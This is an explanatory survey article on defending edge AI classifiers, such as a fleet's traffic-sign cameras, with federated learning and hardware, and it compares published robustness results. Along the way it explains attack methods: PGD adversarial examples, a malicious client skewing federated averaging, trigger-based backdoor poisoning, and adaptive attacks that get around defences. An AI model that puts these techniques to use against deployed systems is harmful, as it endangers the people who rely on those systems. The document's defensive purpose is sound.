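# Federated learning and hardware acceleration as defences for edge AI models

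## Edge models, the attacks on them and the two proposed defences

Edge AI means running machine-learning models on the devices that collect the data, such as phones, cameras, vehicles and sensors, or near them, such as on the gateways that connect them. A car that recognises road signs with its own processor need not wait for a reply from a data centre, and its video can stay in the car. Engineers usually train such a model on large servers, compress it and copy it onto the devices. The devices then use the model for inference, which means turning each new input into an answer.

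Attackers can alter an edge device's inputs, corrupt the model's training, or extract private information from the model and from the messages devices exchange during training. Researchers often propose federated learning and hardware acceleration together as defences. Federated learning trains a shared model while the raw data stay on the devices. Hardware acceleration uses specialised circuits, in the hope that robustness checks too slow for a small general-purpose processor will run fast enough on the device.

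### Why the edge favours the attacker

The operator of a cloud model decides who may query it and can log every query, but an edge device such as a camera on a pole has no such supervision. In their survey *Trustworthy Edge AI*, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) point out that devices in factories, public spaces and remote sites are open to tampering, reverse engineering, theft of cryptographic keys and malicious firmware. *Preparing for the Next AI Frontier*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that an intruder with physical access can also bypass software protections and alter the model directly. An attacker who never touches the device may still control what its sensors record by changing the scene in front of them.

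*Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), reports that anyone with physical or privileged software access to a device can copy the complete model from storage. However, many mobile frameworks compile a model into a form that can make predictions but can't compute the gradients that most strong attacks need, so the attacker first has to rebuild the original model from optimised code.

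Attacks differ in how much knowledge of the model and access to it they require. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and might know the architecture but not the parameters. The white-box case is mostly a worst-case test for a cloud service, but it is a realistic threat to a model that ships inside a product. Since manufacturers tend to install the same model in every unit, an attacker who extracts one copy can use it to attack the whole fleet.

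Federated learning does not remove this exposure. In the standard algorithm, the server sends the entire current model to every participating device in every round, so a malicious participant has white-box access by design. Tsiatsikas and colleagues suggest that federated learning makes theft of the full model much harder because the model is "split among many participants", but the standard algorithm does not split the model.

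The defender has limited memory, battery and computing power. An attacker can take a week on a workstation to prepare one sticker, while the camera has milliseconds to classify the sign it is stuck to. Sen and Dasgupta therefore suggest tiered defences, with light protections on the sensors and heavier ones on gateways that have the resources to run them.

### Four attacks on a traffic-sign camera

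Suppose each of a company's vehicles has a camera and a model that classifies traffic signs. The vehicles also take part in federated learning, so each one both uses the shared model and contributes to it.

In an evasion attack, an attacker gives a trained model an adversarial input, which is altered to make the model misread it. For example, a few black and white stickers on a stop sign can mislead a model even though drivers still see a stop sign. NIST describes a demonstration by Eykholt and colleagues that used stickers of this kind on road signs. *Security, IP protection, Privacy on Federated Learning and Machine Learning Edge Devices* gives a stop sign misread as an 80 km/h limit as its example of a security failure in an autonomous car.

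Suppose that one vehicle in the fleet belongs to the attacker. During training it sends a poisoned update, computed from pictures of stop signs that have a small yellow square on them and are falsely labelled "80 km/h". If enough of this update survives the averaging, the finished model has a backdoor: it classifies ordinary stop signs correctly and fails only on those with a yellow square. This is harder than the sticker attack, because the attacker has to corrupt the training and later display the trigger on the road. In a cruder form of poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model useless for everyone. NIST observes that this usually requires control of a large percentage of the clients.

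In data reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the pictures themselves. Whoever runs the server, or has broken into it, can search for images that would have produced the update one vehicle sent, a technique known as gradient inversion. A successful search could return a street scene with a face or a number plate in it. Because of attacks like this, Sen and Dasgupta call the assumption that withholding raw data guarantees privacy "overly optimistic".

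In membership inference, the attacker already has a photograph and wants to learn only whether it was in the training data. NIST describes a simple test based on the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Training lowers the loss on the examples the model learns from, so the attacker computes the loss on the photograph and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. For the camera, a correct guess would show that one of the company's vehicles had been in a certain street. In a medical study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone would reveal a person's diagnosis.

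Other attacks include stealing a model for its commercial value and designing inputs to drain a battery. Theft also matters for the four attacks above, because it gives the thief white-box access to the model.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging, or FedAvg, in 2017. A round begins when the server sends the current model to a group of clients. A model is, for this purpose, a long list of numbers called weights. Each client computes the loss on its own data, works out the gradient (how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly) and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this a number of times and returns the new weights. The server then combines them:

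w = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (n_K/n) · w_K

Here w₁ to w_K are the weights from the K clients, n₁ to n_K are the numbers of training examples they hold, and n is the total number of examples. Each client's influence is proportional to the number of examples it holds.

Take two vehicles and follow a single weight. Vehicle A holds 300 images and vehicle B holds 100. The weight starts the round at 0.50; local training moves it to 0.54 on A and to 0.70 on B. The server computes

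0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.405 + 0.175 = 0.58

and sends 0.58 out at the start of the next round. An unweighted mean would have given 0.62. In a real model the same sum runs over every weight, often millions of them.

This calculation includes no check that B's number came from honest training. If B's owner wants the shared weight to be 0.90, B can send 1.98, because 0.405 + 0.25 × 1.98 = 0.90. The owner has to guess what A will send, but this is easy late in training, when honestly trained weights hardly change.

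The arithmetic does not hide anything from the server either. The server sent 0.50 to B and got 0.70 back, so it can calculate that B's images moved this weight by +0.20. Gradient inversion works from a full list of such changes. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server receives only the sum 300 × 0.54 + 100 × 0.70 = 232, which it divides by 400 to get the same 0.58. But if B sends 1.98, the sum rises to 360 and the server cannot identify which vehicle raised it. Sen and Dasgupta describe this as a trade-off between privacy and the ability to inspect updates for malicious behaviour.

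Even a server that sees every update may be unable to tell whether an unusual one comes from an attacker. B's 0.70 could be legitimate if B drives in a region where the signs look different. Data whose distributions differ between clients are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) and are normal on edge devices.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure resistance to them

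Let f be a classifier, x an image written as a list of pixel values, and y its correct label. An altered image x + δ is an adversarial example, within a perturbation budget ε, if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The first condition limits the change and the second requires a wrong answer. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer t, such as "80 km/h", replaces the second condition with f(x + δ) = t. NIST calls this a targeted attack.

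The bars around δ denote a measure of its size, and the meaning of the budget depends on which measure is used. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so a budget on it limits the total change. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels changed. A sticker changes a few pixels by far more than 8, so a model that withstands every change within that ℓ∞ budget may still misread the stickered sign.

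Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made a standard test, searches for a harmful δ in small steps. For the ℓ∞ norm its rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Unlike training, which changes the weights to lower the loss, PGD changes the image to raise it. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, and α is the step size. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the budget ε around the original image or outside the valid range. If a pixel starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and its gradient stays positive, it reaches 108 after four steps and Π holds it there, while other pixels may still be changing. PGD-20 takes twenty steps, whereas the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one.

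Each step requires a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to obtain the gradient. An attacker runs these steps once per picture, but a defender who uses adversarial training runs them repeatedly, because the method generates such pictures throughout the learning process.

PGD in this form needs white-box access. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from the model's confidence scores, or run PGD on a substitute model. The resulting inputs often fool the real model too, because different models tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

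Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack has altered them. If a model gets 920 of 1,000 sign images right, and 500 right after PGD-20 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8, its clean accuracy is 92% and its robust accuracy is 50% (invented figures). Robust accuracy means little unless the attack, norm, budget and number of steps are reported with it. It is also an upper bound on worst-case accuracy within that budget, because a stronger attack may cause errors on images where PGD-20 failed.

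An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, is usually a better way to search for adversarial examples. Suppose engineers add a step that rounds pixel values before the model receives them. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so plain PGD has no direction to follow and stalls. Measured robust accuracy then rises sharply, even though the adversarial examples may all still exist. An adaptive attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, which gives PGD a usable gradient again. If the defence is a detector that rejects suspicious images, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss and searches for an image that fools both the model and the detector. NIST observes that the field has a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks, and it calls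 for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks.

### What hardware can contribute

An accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, built to run neural networks faster or with less energy than a general-purpose processor. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplications and additions, and an accelerator performs many of them in parallel. Designers often prototype accelerators on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture. Speed alone does not make a model more robust, because an accelerator that computes the same function gives the same wrong answer to the stickered sign.

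Hardware can help a defence by running a check faster. The camera might examine the model's internal activity for signs of manipulation during each classification, and dedicated circuits could keep that check within the time and energy available. Running the check faster does not make it better at detecting manipulation, so an adaptive attacker who can evade the slower version can still evade it.

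The chip can also make the computation unpredictable by switching at random between several numerical precisions, so that the attacker cannot know which variant of the model will process the picture. The attacker may still look for one change to the picture that works on most of the variants, so a fair test has to include attacks that average over the random choices.

Hardware can also isolate secrets in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor separated from the rest of the system so that other software cannot see the weights, keys or client updates inside it. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) applies this isolation to adversarial attacks. Hiding the camera model's weights or gradients would turn a white-box attacker into something closer to a black-box one, but it would not correct the model's mistakes.

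Attackers can also target the added hardware. *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, a 2026 conference paper, covers deliberately induced faults, leaks through side channels such as timing or power use, and malicious circuits hidden in accelerators. It also proposes a low-overhead monitor that would use the chip's performance counters to detect when a network's execution departs from its usual pattern.

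### The combined proposal and its separate claims

Surveys differ in how they present the combination of federated learning and hardware, and they can mean different things by "hardware". *Systemization of Knowledge* (2023), which reviews defences in both centralised and federated settings, claims that defences designed jointly with hardware outperform software-only defences and can meet real-world limits on delay. It lists adversarial inputs, model poisoning and induced faults as threats, so its case for hardware concerns robustness rather than privacy. Sen and Dasgupta propose a layered framework with federated learning, secure aggregation, robust aggregation and adversarial training. Their framework uses hardware mainly to verify software at start-up, store keys and isolate computations, not to speed up checks on incoming images.

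For the camera fleet, the combined proposal amounts to three claims: the vehicles' images stay private, training withstands a malicious vehicle, and the finished model withstands a sign altered with stickers. Each claim needs its own evidence. *FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats adversarial training as something engineers must add to a federated system, and identifies its memory and computing demands as the obstacle on edge devices. The table of threats and remedies in Sen and Dasgupta's survey lists poisoning as an attack on the federated learning layer, with robust aggregation as the remedy.

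The third claim may have the least evidence on actual devices. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that roughly a third of the attack papers in their review covered adversarial attacks, while no defence paper addressed them. Their search probably exaggerates the gap, since it excluded work on federated training and required phrases such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML", which would miss many papers on chip design.

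The table below records what each defence is meant to do, which is a lower bar than whether it works.

| Defence | Adversarial input | Poisoned update | Data reconstruction | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning with FedAvg | No | No; gives clients a route to attack | Partly: raw data stay on the device, updates leave it | No |
| Secure aggregation | No | No; hides individual updates from inspection | Yes, from a single client's update | No; the finished model can still leak |
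| Differential privacy | No | Partly: limits the influence of one record or client | Yes | Yes |
| Robust aggregation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Randomised smoothing | Yes | Only in variants applied during training | No | No |
| Accelerated input check | Yes | Some designs look for backdoor triggers | No | No |
| Randomised computation in hardware | Yes | No | No | No |
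| Trusted execution environment | Indirectly, by hiding the model | Partly: can verify the training code, not the honesty of the data | Yes, if it shields the updates | No; the answers can still leak |

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result, usually by adding noise. It covers both privacy columns, but its protection depends on where the noise is added. If each vehicle adds noise before sending its update, the update has some protection even from the server. If the server adds it after collecting the updates, the server still has to be trusted, and the guarantee holds only against people who see the result.

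## Federated adversarial training and its measured effect

Federated averaging alone does not make a model harder to fool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked with PGD-40 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 out of 255. A centrally trained model had a clean accuracy of 94.26% and a federated one 85.81%, but both had a robust accuracy of 0%. The result was the same on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes.

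Other groups found similar results. In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) measured 0.0% accuracy under attack for a federated model that classified 82.61% of unaltered handwritten characters correctly. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, Li, Gao and Wang (2023) measured 0.02% accuracy under attack for a large federated network on CIFAR-10. If a camera fleet adopted federated learning and changed nothing else, its sign classifier would probably fail against a white-box attacker about as completely as before.

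### The min-max objective and one federated round

Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it, looks for the weights w that solve

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

E stands for the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a change δ within the budget. The outer minimum means that the defender chooses weights to keep this worst-case loss low on average. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate it with a few PGD steps. The trained model tends to resist attacks similar to those used in training, at roughly the same budget, but may have little resistance to other attacks.

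In federated learning the examples lie in K separate sets, and the objective becomes a weighted sum with the same weights that FedAvg uses:

min over w of (n₁/n) · F₁(w) + … + (n_K/n) · F_K(w)

Each F_k(w) is the expression E[ max … ] from above, averaged over the examples of client k alone.

In the camera fleet, a round differs from ordinary FedAvg only in the local training. Each vehicle takes a batch of its own sign pictures, runs PGD on them against its copy of the model, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. It has to run the attack again for the next batch because the weights have changed. The altered pictures stay in the vehicle, like the originals. The attack steps multiply the computation needed for training, and the server has no easy way to check whether a vehicle has carried them out. *Lorica* (2025), a paper on personalised robust models, notes that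 most methods of this kind assume benign clients.

If every client took part in every round and took a single gradient step, the weighted average of their models would equal one step of central adversarial training on the pooled batches. Real systems let clients take many steps between averages to save communication. From the second step on, each client generates perturbations against its own copy of the model, which has diverged from the shared one, so these may not be the perturbations that would increase the shared model's loss most.

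### The first federated version

Zizzo and colleagues believed they were the first to study federated learning combined with adversarial training. They began with an idealised setting in which 51 clients held equal shares of the data, all took part in every round, and half of each batch was adversarial examples.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | PGD steps | Robust accuracy, central | Robust accuracy, federated | Clean accuracy, central | Clean accuracy, federated |
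|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 40 | 92.76% | 90.92% | 99.15% | 99.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.15 | 15 | 80.35% | 69.41% | 89.33% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 38.58% | 35.59% | 75.20% | 70.29% |

Only Fashion-MNIST shows a large fall in robust accuracy, from 80.35% to 69.4%. However, the setup favoured federated training on the two greyscale datasets, because clients sent their updates after every batch, which keeps the process close to central training.

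The more realistic test used FE-MNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, divided among 3,500 users by writer. With three clients per round and a budget of 0.3, training failed to converge both with the usual half share of adversarial examples and with adversarial examples alone. It converged after a warm-up of 200 rounds with 10% adversarial examples, followed by 2,300 rounds with 80%. The resulting model reached a robust accuracy of 33.69% and a clean accuracy of 72.28%, compared with 37.21% and 82.11% for central adversarial training, which needed a similar warm-up.

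Zizzo and colleagues then repeated the attack with 100 PGD steps and 40 random starting points, and the robust accuracy of all their FE-MNIST models dropped by 10 to 20%. If those are percentage points, the best federated model's robust accuracy was between 14% and 24% under this attack. They called the drop larger than expected and had not found its cause. They also noted that finding the schedule required a search over settings, and that engineers in many federated systems have no pooled data for such a search.

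### Why differing client data hurt

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a client with many examples of one class and few of another learns a decision boundary that favours the common class, and that adversarial training makes this bias worse than plain training would. The client makes its adversarial examples from the same images, so they are just as imbalanced, and they are harder to fit than clean ones. In their explanation, averaging many such models widens the gap between classes and between clients.

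An example with invented numbers shows how little error a robust boundary tolerates. Suppose the model takes a single measurement from each sign, which is 0.30 for every stop sign and 0.70 for every "80 km/h" sign, and classifies anything below a threshold as a stop sign. Any threshold between 0.30 and 0.70 gives perfect clean accuracy. An attacker who can shift the measurement by up to 0.15 can move a stop sign up to 0.45 and an "80 km/h" sign down to 0.55, so a robust threshold has to lie between those two values. Vehicle A has 300 images, mostly of stop signs, and training on perturbed stop signs raises its threshold to 0.62. Vehicle B has 100 images, mostly of "80 km/h" signs, and its threshold settles at 0.42. The server weights the thresholds by image count and computes 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.57. The shared model still classifies every unaltered sign correctly, but an attacker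 can make it classify every "80 km/h" sign as a stop sign.

*Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) traces the problem to the inner maximisation, where the perturbations inherit the bias of the local model that produced them. It reports that client models drift further apart as the training attack gets stronger. On this account, strengthening the attack, the usual way to increase robustness, makes federated training harder. The paper proposes Slack Federated Adversarial Training, which loosens the objective to limit this effect.

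Zhang and colleagues measured how much non-IID data reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. With FedAvg and PGD-based adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 57.99% on IID data to 46.84% on non-IID data, and robust accuracy fell from 31.95% to 26.79%. Robust accuracy here is an average over four attacks (FGSM, PGD, MIM and CW). Because the average includes the one-step FGSM, it is probably higher than the share of images the models classify correctly under all four attacks.

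They also tried three alternatives to FedAvg, some designed for clients whose data differ, and four other versions of adversarial training. On non-IID data, all twenty combinations reached a robust accuracy between 26.5% and 29.2%, while clean accuracy ranged from 42% to 62%. Better algorithms recovered much of the lost clean accuracy but hardly any of the robustness.

### DBFAT: reweighting and a global reference

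The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, Decision Boundary based Federated Adversarial Training (DBFAT), changes the loss that each client minimises:

ρ · CE(f_loc(x_adv), y) + β · KL(f_loc(x_adv) ‖ f_glo(x))

Here f_loc is the client's own model, f_glo is the global model, and x_adv is the attacked version of image x. CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of class probabilities differs from another.

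The weight ρ gives more influence to images near the decision boundary. To estimate the distance, the client counts how many PGD steps it takes before the model misclassifies the image; call this number dᵢ for image i. The weight is then

ρᵢ = 1 − dᵢ / (d₁ + … + d_m)

for a batch of m images. If four images need 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, the sum is 10 and their weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

The second term pulls the local model's output on the attacked image towards the global model's output on the clean one. TRADES, an established method for centralised training, has a similar term but uses the model's own output on the clean image as the reference. In a federated system, that model would be biased towards local data, whereas the global model reflects training on every client's data.

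The experiments spread the training data over 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. For CIFAR-10, the attack budget was again 0.031. The final test was AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that has become a popular benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes its four parts: two automated versions of PGD, a black-box random search called Square, and an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary. It also cites the checklist by Carlini and colleagues that AutoAttack was a response to, which requires attacks to be diverse, to have converged and to be adapted to the defence. AutoAttack meets the first two requirements but isn't adaptive, because its settings are fixed.

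| Training method (CIFAR-10, FedAvg) | IID: clean | IID: PGD-20 | IID: AutoAttack | Non-IID: clean | Non-IID: PGD-20 | Non-IID: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78.80% | 1.06% | 1.23% | 61.10% | 2.67% | 1.28% |
| PGD-based | 58.75% | 26.11% | 22.09% | 15.27% | 13.00% | 8.63% |
| ALP | 63.23% | 28.49% | 23.97% | 32.91% | 20.19% | 15.83% |
| TRADES | 68.58% | 25.49% | 20.89% | 46.30% | 22.05% | 17.85% |
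| AVMixup | 70.28% | 26.34% | 22.25% | 48.23% | 24.25% | 19.43% |
| DBFAT | 72.21% | 29.03% | 24.25% | 52.24% | 27.02% | 21.20% |

DBFAT scores highest in every column except clean accuracy, where plain training does better. Under AutoAttack, it beats the next best method by 1.8 points on non-IID data and 0.3 points on IID data. On three larger non-IID datasets, its lead ranges from 0.2 points (a twelve-class subset of ImageNet) to 3 points (CIFAR-100). The tables don't show how much results vary across repeated runs, so the smallest leads may be noise. Even with DBFAT, an attacker succeeds on most of the images the model would otherwise classify correctly.

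The non-IID figure of 15.27% for PGD-based training is hard to reconcile with the 46.84% that the same paper reports for the same dataset, training method and federated algorithm. The paper divides the data in several ways, and a more uneven division may account for the difference. If so, the harm from non-IID data depends so heavily on the division that one figure is little guide to the effect on another fleet.

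Removing DBFAT's global reference, which is meant to protect clean accuracy, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.16% to 51.04%. Surprisingly, removing the reweighting, which is meant to improve robustness, lowered clean accuracy more, to 48.44%. It also lowered average robust accuracy from 27.80% to 25.89%. By the formula above, however, reweighting should have very little effect in a batch of realistic size. For 100 images that need between 1 and 20 steps, with an average of ten, the weights range only from 0.98 to 0.999. Either the code rescales the weights, or training is so sensitive that small changes can move the result by several points.

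The value of β matters much more. On MNIST, average robust accuracy was 53.22% at β = 1.5 and 26.64% at β = 4. Engineers may not get the published results if they cannot pool data to tune β, a difficulty that Zizzo and colleagues raised.

Zhang and colleagues did not design an attack specifically against DBFAT. This omission is less serious than it would be for a filter or a detector, because both parts of DBFAT operate only during training. After training, the attacker faces an ordinary network with usable gradients, for which AutoAttack is a reasonable test.

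### Clients that share perturbations

The adversarial examples a client generates reflect only its own model and data, so another approach is to let clients train on each other's examples. *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such method, EFAT. The server first trains an initial model on a labelled public dataset and gives each client that model and a random part of the dataset. Each client generates adversarial examples from its part of the public data and exchanges them with the other clients. It then trains on its unaltered private data, its own adversarial examples, and those it receives. Private images stay on the client, and a client cannot weaken the attacks it receives by changing its own model.

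EFAT raised accuracy against black-box PGD-20 attacks on CIFAR-10, in experiments with five clients and perturbation budgets of 16/255 for training and 16/255 and 8/255 for testing. With the most skewed data and 5% of the public dataset per client, EFAT reached 67.46% accuracy, compared with 64.62% for ordinary federated adversarial training. With 10% of the public dataset per client, EFAT reached 68.43%, compared with 59.80%.

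A second experiment used five collections of digits that differ in style, such as scanned handwriting and house numbers from street photographs. Four collections acted as clients, and a model trained on the fifth produced the attacks. EFAT did best in three of the five arrangements. When the attacking model was trained on synthetic digits, EFAT raised accuracy from 61.78% to 85.84%, but a variant that shared public data without adversarial training on it reached 78.06%. Much of the gain in this experiment therefore seems to come from training on the kinds of data other clients hold, whether or not the data is perturbed. On CIFAR-10, however, the same variant scored about 20 points below the baseline.

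These accuracies are far higher than the 20 to 30% that Zhang and colleagues report, mainly because the attacker is weaker. Luo and colleagues tested only black-box attacks, arguing that an attacker doesn't normally know the model's parameters, but every client in standard federated learning does. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of federated vision–language models for medical images, more cautiously assumes that the attacker controls one hospital machine and has the model's architecture, weights and gradients. The accuracy comparison is also unreliable because Luo and colleagues' baseline had almost the same clean accuracy on IID data (72.21%) as on the most skewed data (72.46%), whereas differences between clients' data normally lower accuracy.

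EFAT also needs a public dataset with the right labels. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) uses a similar dataset. Each client receives a random share of a common dataset with equal numbers from every class, adds it to its own skewed data, and trains on PGD examples and noisy copies of the mixture. In the experiment, the common dataset is taken from the training data. A real fleet would have to collect such pictures, and if they came from the vehicles, some raw data would leave the device.

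### Results from medicine in 2026

Brain–computer interfaces read electrical signals from the scalp (EEG) and translate them into commands. In *SAFE*, Jia, Chen and Wu (2026) treated each person as a client and tested the shared model on a person whose data was not used in training, across five datasets. Pixel budgets don't apply to EEG, so they set the ℓ∞ budget as a multiple of the signal's standard deviation. The multiple ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 for white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) and from 0.01 to 0.1 for black-box attacks (Square and RayS).

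SAFE combines three measures. Clients train on FGSM examples, which weak hardware can compute. They also perturb the model's weights during training to find values that still work well after small changes. Each client keeps its own normalisation layers instead of sharing them. These layers rescale signals by the mean and spread of the current batch.

| Imagined movements, six classes | Clean | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks |
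|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 35.53% | 10.28% | 26.20% |
| FedAvg with adversarial training only | 26.11% | 20.27% | 25.51% |
| Local normalisation only | 42.27% | 12.94% | 40.85% |
| All three measures (SAFE) | 41.86% | 27.75% | 41.32% |

Guessing would score about 17% on this task, so adversarial training alone raised accuracy under attack from below chance to slightly above it, while reducing clean accuracy by nine points. Adding local normalisation and weight perturbation restored the lost clean accuracy and improved robustness. On an easier two-class task, where guessing scores 50%, the complete method raised white-box accuracy from 67.04% to 75.11%. All the attacks were standard. SAFE's normalisation makes each prediction depend on the other signals in the same test batch, and an adaptive attacker would try to exploit or average out this dependence.

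In *Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Liverpool, Kongtongvattana (2026) added PGD examples to federated training for models that trace thin instruments in X-ray images. The perturbations had a training budget of 0.01 and were based on both the local and the global model. Kongtongvattana tested the models only on unaltered images, so the results measure "robustness" to differences between hospitals' data, not accuracy under attack. The results were mixed. On X-rays of animals, the overlap between predicted and true outlines after 25 rounds was 43.86%, against 32.92% for FedAvg, but by round 50 the lead had shrunk to 47.67% against 45.80%. With eight clients instead of four, the method finished below FedAvg, at 41.81% against 44.18%.

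The image studies that did attack their models, starting with Zizzo and colleagues, all used ℓ∞ budgets, which limit how much each pixel can change. Their robust accuracies therefore do not apply to attacks such as a sticker on a stop sign, which can change a small area of the image by a large amount.

### Whether varied client data add robustness

Some researchers suggest that federated learning itself makes models more robust, because clients' data differ and averaging dilutes any single influence. Li and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They stopped training central and federated models at the same clean accuracy, then attacked them with PGD-10 (ℓ∞ budget 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 2/255 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet).

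On CIFAR-10, large networks trained without adversarial training had robust accuracies of 0.01% and 0.05%, too low for a useful comparison. With adversarial training, the federated model reached 36.44% robust accuracy and the central model 23.27%, both at about 80% clean accuracy, but the central model's training had been stopped well before it finished. Fully trained, the central model reached 46.09% robust and 89.46% clean accuracy, compared with 39.11% and 81.05% for the federated model. On the ImageNet subset, the federated model had higher robust accuracy in both comparisons, with 41.13% against 32.84% after full training and nearly equal clean accuracy.

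Variation between clients' data cannot explain these differences, because Li and colleagues divided the images among 100 clients at random, making the data IID. The central and federated runs also used different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings, any of which can affect robustness. Jia and colleagues also found that plain FedAvg beat plain central training on EEG data under strong attacks, and thought differences between people were the likely reason. But their two procedures differed in batch size and schedule, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

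A cleaner test keeps the federated procedure fixed and varies only how the data are divided among clients. When Zhang and colleagues divided the data unevenly, robust accuracy fell in all twenty combinations of methods. *RobQFL* (2025) applied the same test to quantum federated learning, in which clients train quantum circuits instead of neural networks. When each client held only a few of the MNIST digit classes, its summary robustness score dropped from 0.151 to 0.077 at a perturbation budget of 0.10, and the benefits of adversarial training disappeared or reversed.

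There is better support for the narrower claim that differences between clients' data can hinder black-box attacks. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred less often to the federated model when the clients' data were more varied and more widely dispersed. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyses systems in which each client ends up with a somewhat different model. It defines transferability as the gap between the loss that an adversarial example causes on the attacker's model and the loss it causes on the victim's, so a small gap means that the attack carries over. Its theorem bounds this gap by a term that grows with the difference between the two clients' mix of classes, plus a term for the size of the gradients.

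The theorem gives only an upper bound on the gap. When clients have similar data and the gradient term is also small, the gap must be small, so the clients share weaknesses. Clients with dissimilar data may have a large gap, but the theorem does not guarantee it, and an attack could still transfer. The protection also disappears when all devices run the same model and the attacker has a copy. In CIFAR-10 tests by Li and colleagues, 71.94% of successful attacks on a centrally trained model also fooled the federated one, compared with 99.83% when the attacks came from another federated model.

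For backdoors, *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports a similar reversal. Varied client data at first made backdoors less effective and less predictable. Once attackers adjusted the timing of their attacks and the data they used, the variety helped them, because malicious clients were harder to distinguish from honest ones that had overfitted to unusual data.

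## Fitting adversarial training onto small devices

Federated adversarial training has to run on processors that engineers probably chose to run a sign classifier, not to train one. It requires extra computation and often more memory than the device has available.

### Passes per batch

In ordinary training, a device makes one forward and one backward pass per batch of images. Each PGD step adds another pair of passes, so training against an n-step attack takes n + 1 pairs per batch, with n to build the altered images and one to update the weights. Single-step FGSM therefore takes two pairs, seven-step PGD takes eight and PGD-10 takes eleven.

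The increase in running time can be smaller, because an attack step does not need gradients for the weights. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass, the gradient through the layers and the gradient for the weights each take about one unit of time. Ordinary training then takes 3 units per batch, and adversarial training with seven attack steps takes 7 × 2 + 3 = 17, or 5.7 times as long. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, cite a range of 3 to 10 times from earlier work.

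The simplest way to save computation is to use fewer attack steps. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Lorica*, training with 3, 10 and 15 PGD steps gave robust accuracies of 50.66%, 57.52% and 59.12%. Going from 3 steps to 10 added about seven points but required nearly three times as many passes through the network. These accuracies call for some caution because several baselines in the same paper score higher under attack than on clean images. This should not happen, since an attacker can always leave an image unaltered.

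"Free" adversarial training uses each backward pass both to alter the images and to update the weights. Hong and colleagues compared it with ordinary PGD training by a small share of the users, using digit images and about the same total computation. The free method had higher robust accuracy (47.1% versus 44.9%) but lower clean accuracy (63.6% versus 85.6%).

### Why memory is often the tighter limit

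During training, a device has to store the weights, their gradients, the optimiser's running values and every layer's outputs (activations), which it keeps until the backward pass has used them. PGD steps run one after another and can reuse the same space, so adversarial training of a given network needs hardly more memory than ordinary training.

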